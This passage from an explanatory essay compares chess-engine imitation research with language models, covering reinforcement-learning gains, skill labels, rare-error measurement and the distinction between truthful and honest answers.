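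Reinforcement learning can add a lot of skill. In the mathematics experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 18.9% of problems from AIME, an American school competition, before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, it solved between 27% and 29%, depending on the run. So when a finished chatbot outperforms experts, its abilities don't show how much imitation alone could have achieved, and neither do AlphaGo Master's wins.

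The same caution applies to its failures. Balog and Bakken note that developers optimize these models to be helpful assistants, and a model rewarded for correct answers may have lost the ability to give the wrong answers a child would. The older experiments are better evidence here because GPT-3 in the TruthfulQA tests and the GPT-4 family models in the weak-to-strong work had learned only to predict text before the experiments began. Running the pupil test on a model trained only to predict text, with real pupils' answers to continue, would separate the effects of imitation from those of later training.

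### What board games leave out

Chess has a score that everyone accepts, but advice and research have no scale that runs from beginner to world champion. The finding that engines trained to copy human moves fall hundreds of rating points short of the best players therefore has no equivalent for language models doing that work. The success of anchored search is also less reassuring there, because it relied on a reward that exactly matched what the players wanted.

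A chess position has few legal moves, so players who agree usually choose the same one and their votes are easy to count. People can word the same advice in thousands of ways, so the most probable wording may belong to a minority view, just as ChessFormer could choose an unpopular knight move because several knight moves began with the same letter. The gains from top-choice play should carry over to short factual answers, as they did for Abreu and colleagues, but there's less reason to expect them in long writing. A small set of moves also leaves little room for the kind of combination that produced answers no expert knew.

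The findings about error rates depend on having a huge number of comparable decisions. Suppose people take some harmful action once in 10,000 opportunities. To measure that rate to within 20% either way, researchers need about 100 instances, and so about a million similar decisions. Lichess can supply that many, but hospitals, governments and most other places where a rare mistake would matter can't. A chess network that took the clock into account blundered at almost exactly the human rate, but outside games it would be very hard to find out whether a model trained to imitate people caused a rare disaster as often as they do.

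Chess ratings also indicate the skill of the players a network is imitating. Most text has no reliable label for its author's ability, and a school grade is a poor substitute, since one class may contain both fluent and struggling readers. This makes the results on skill conditioning, where one network could be set to many levels, less applicable to language models. It also makes transcendence difficult to establish, because that requires knowing how good the best source was.

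Finally, a chess move asserts nothing, so it can't be a lie. Burns and colleagues distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which reports what the model represents as true. When GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, its answer was false, but the words alone can't show whether it was dishonest. Based only on the moves, participants judged Maia to be human about as often as they judged the human player to be.
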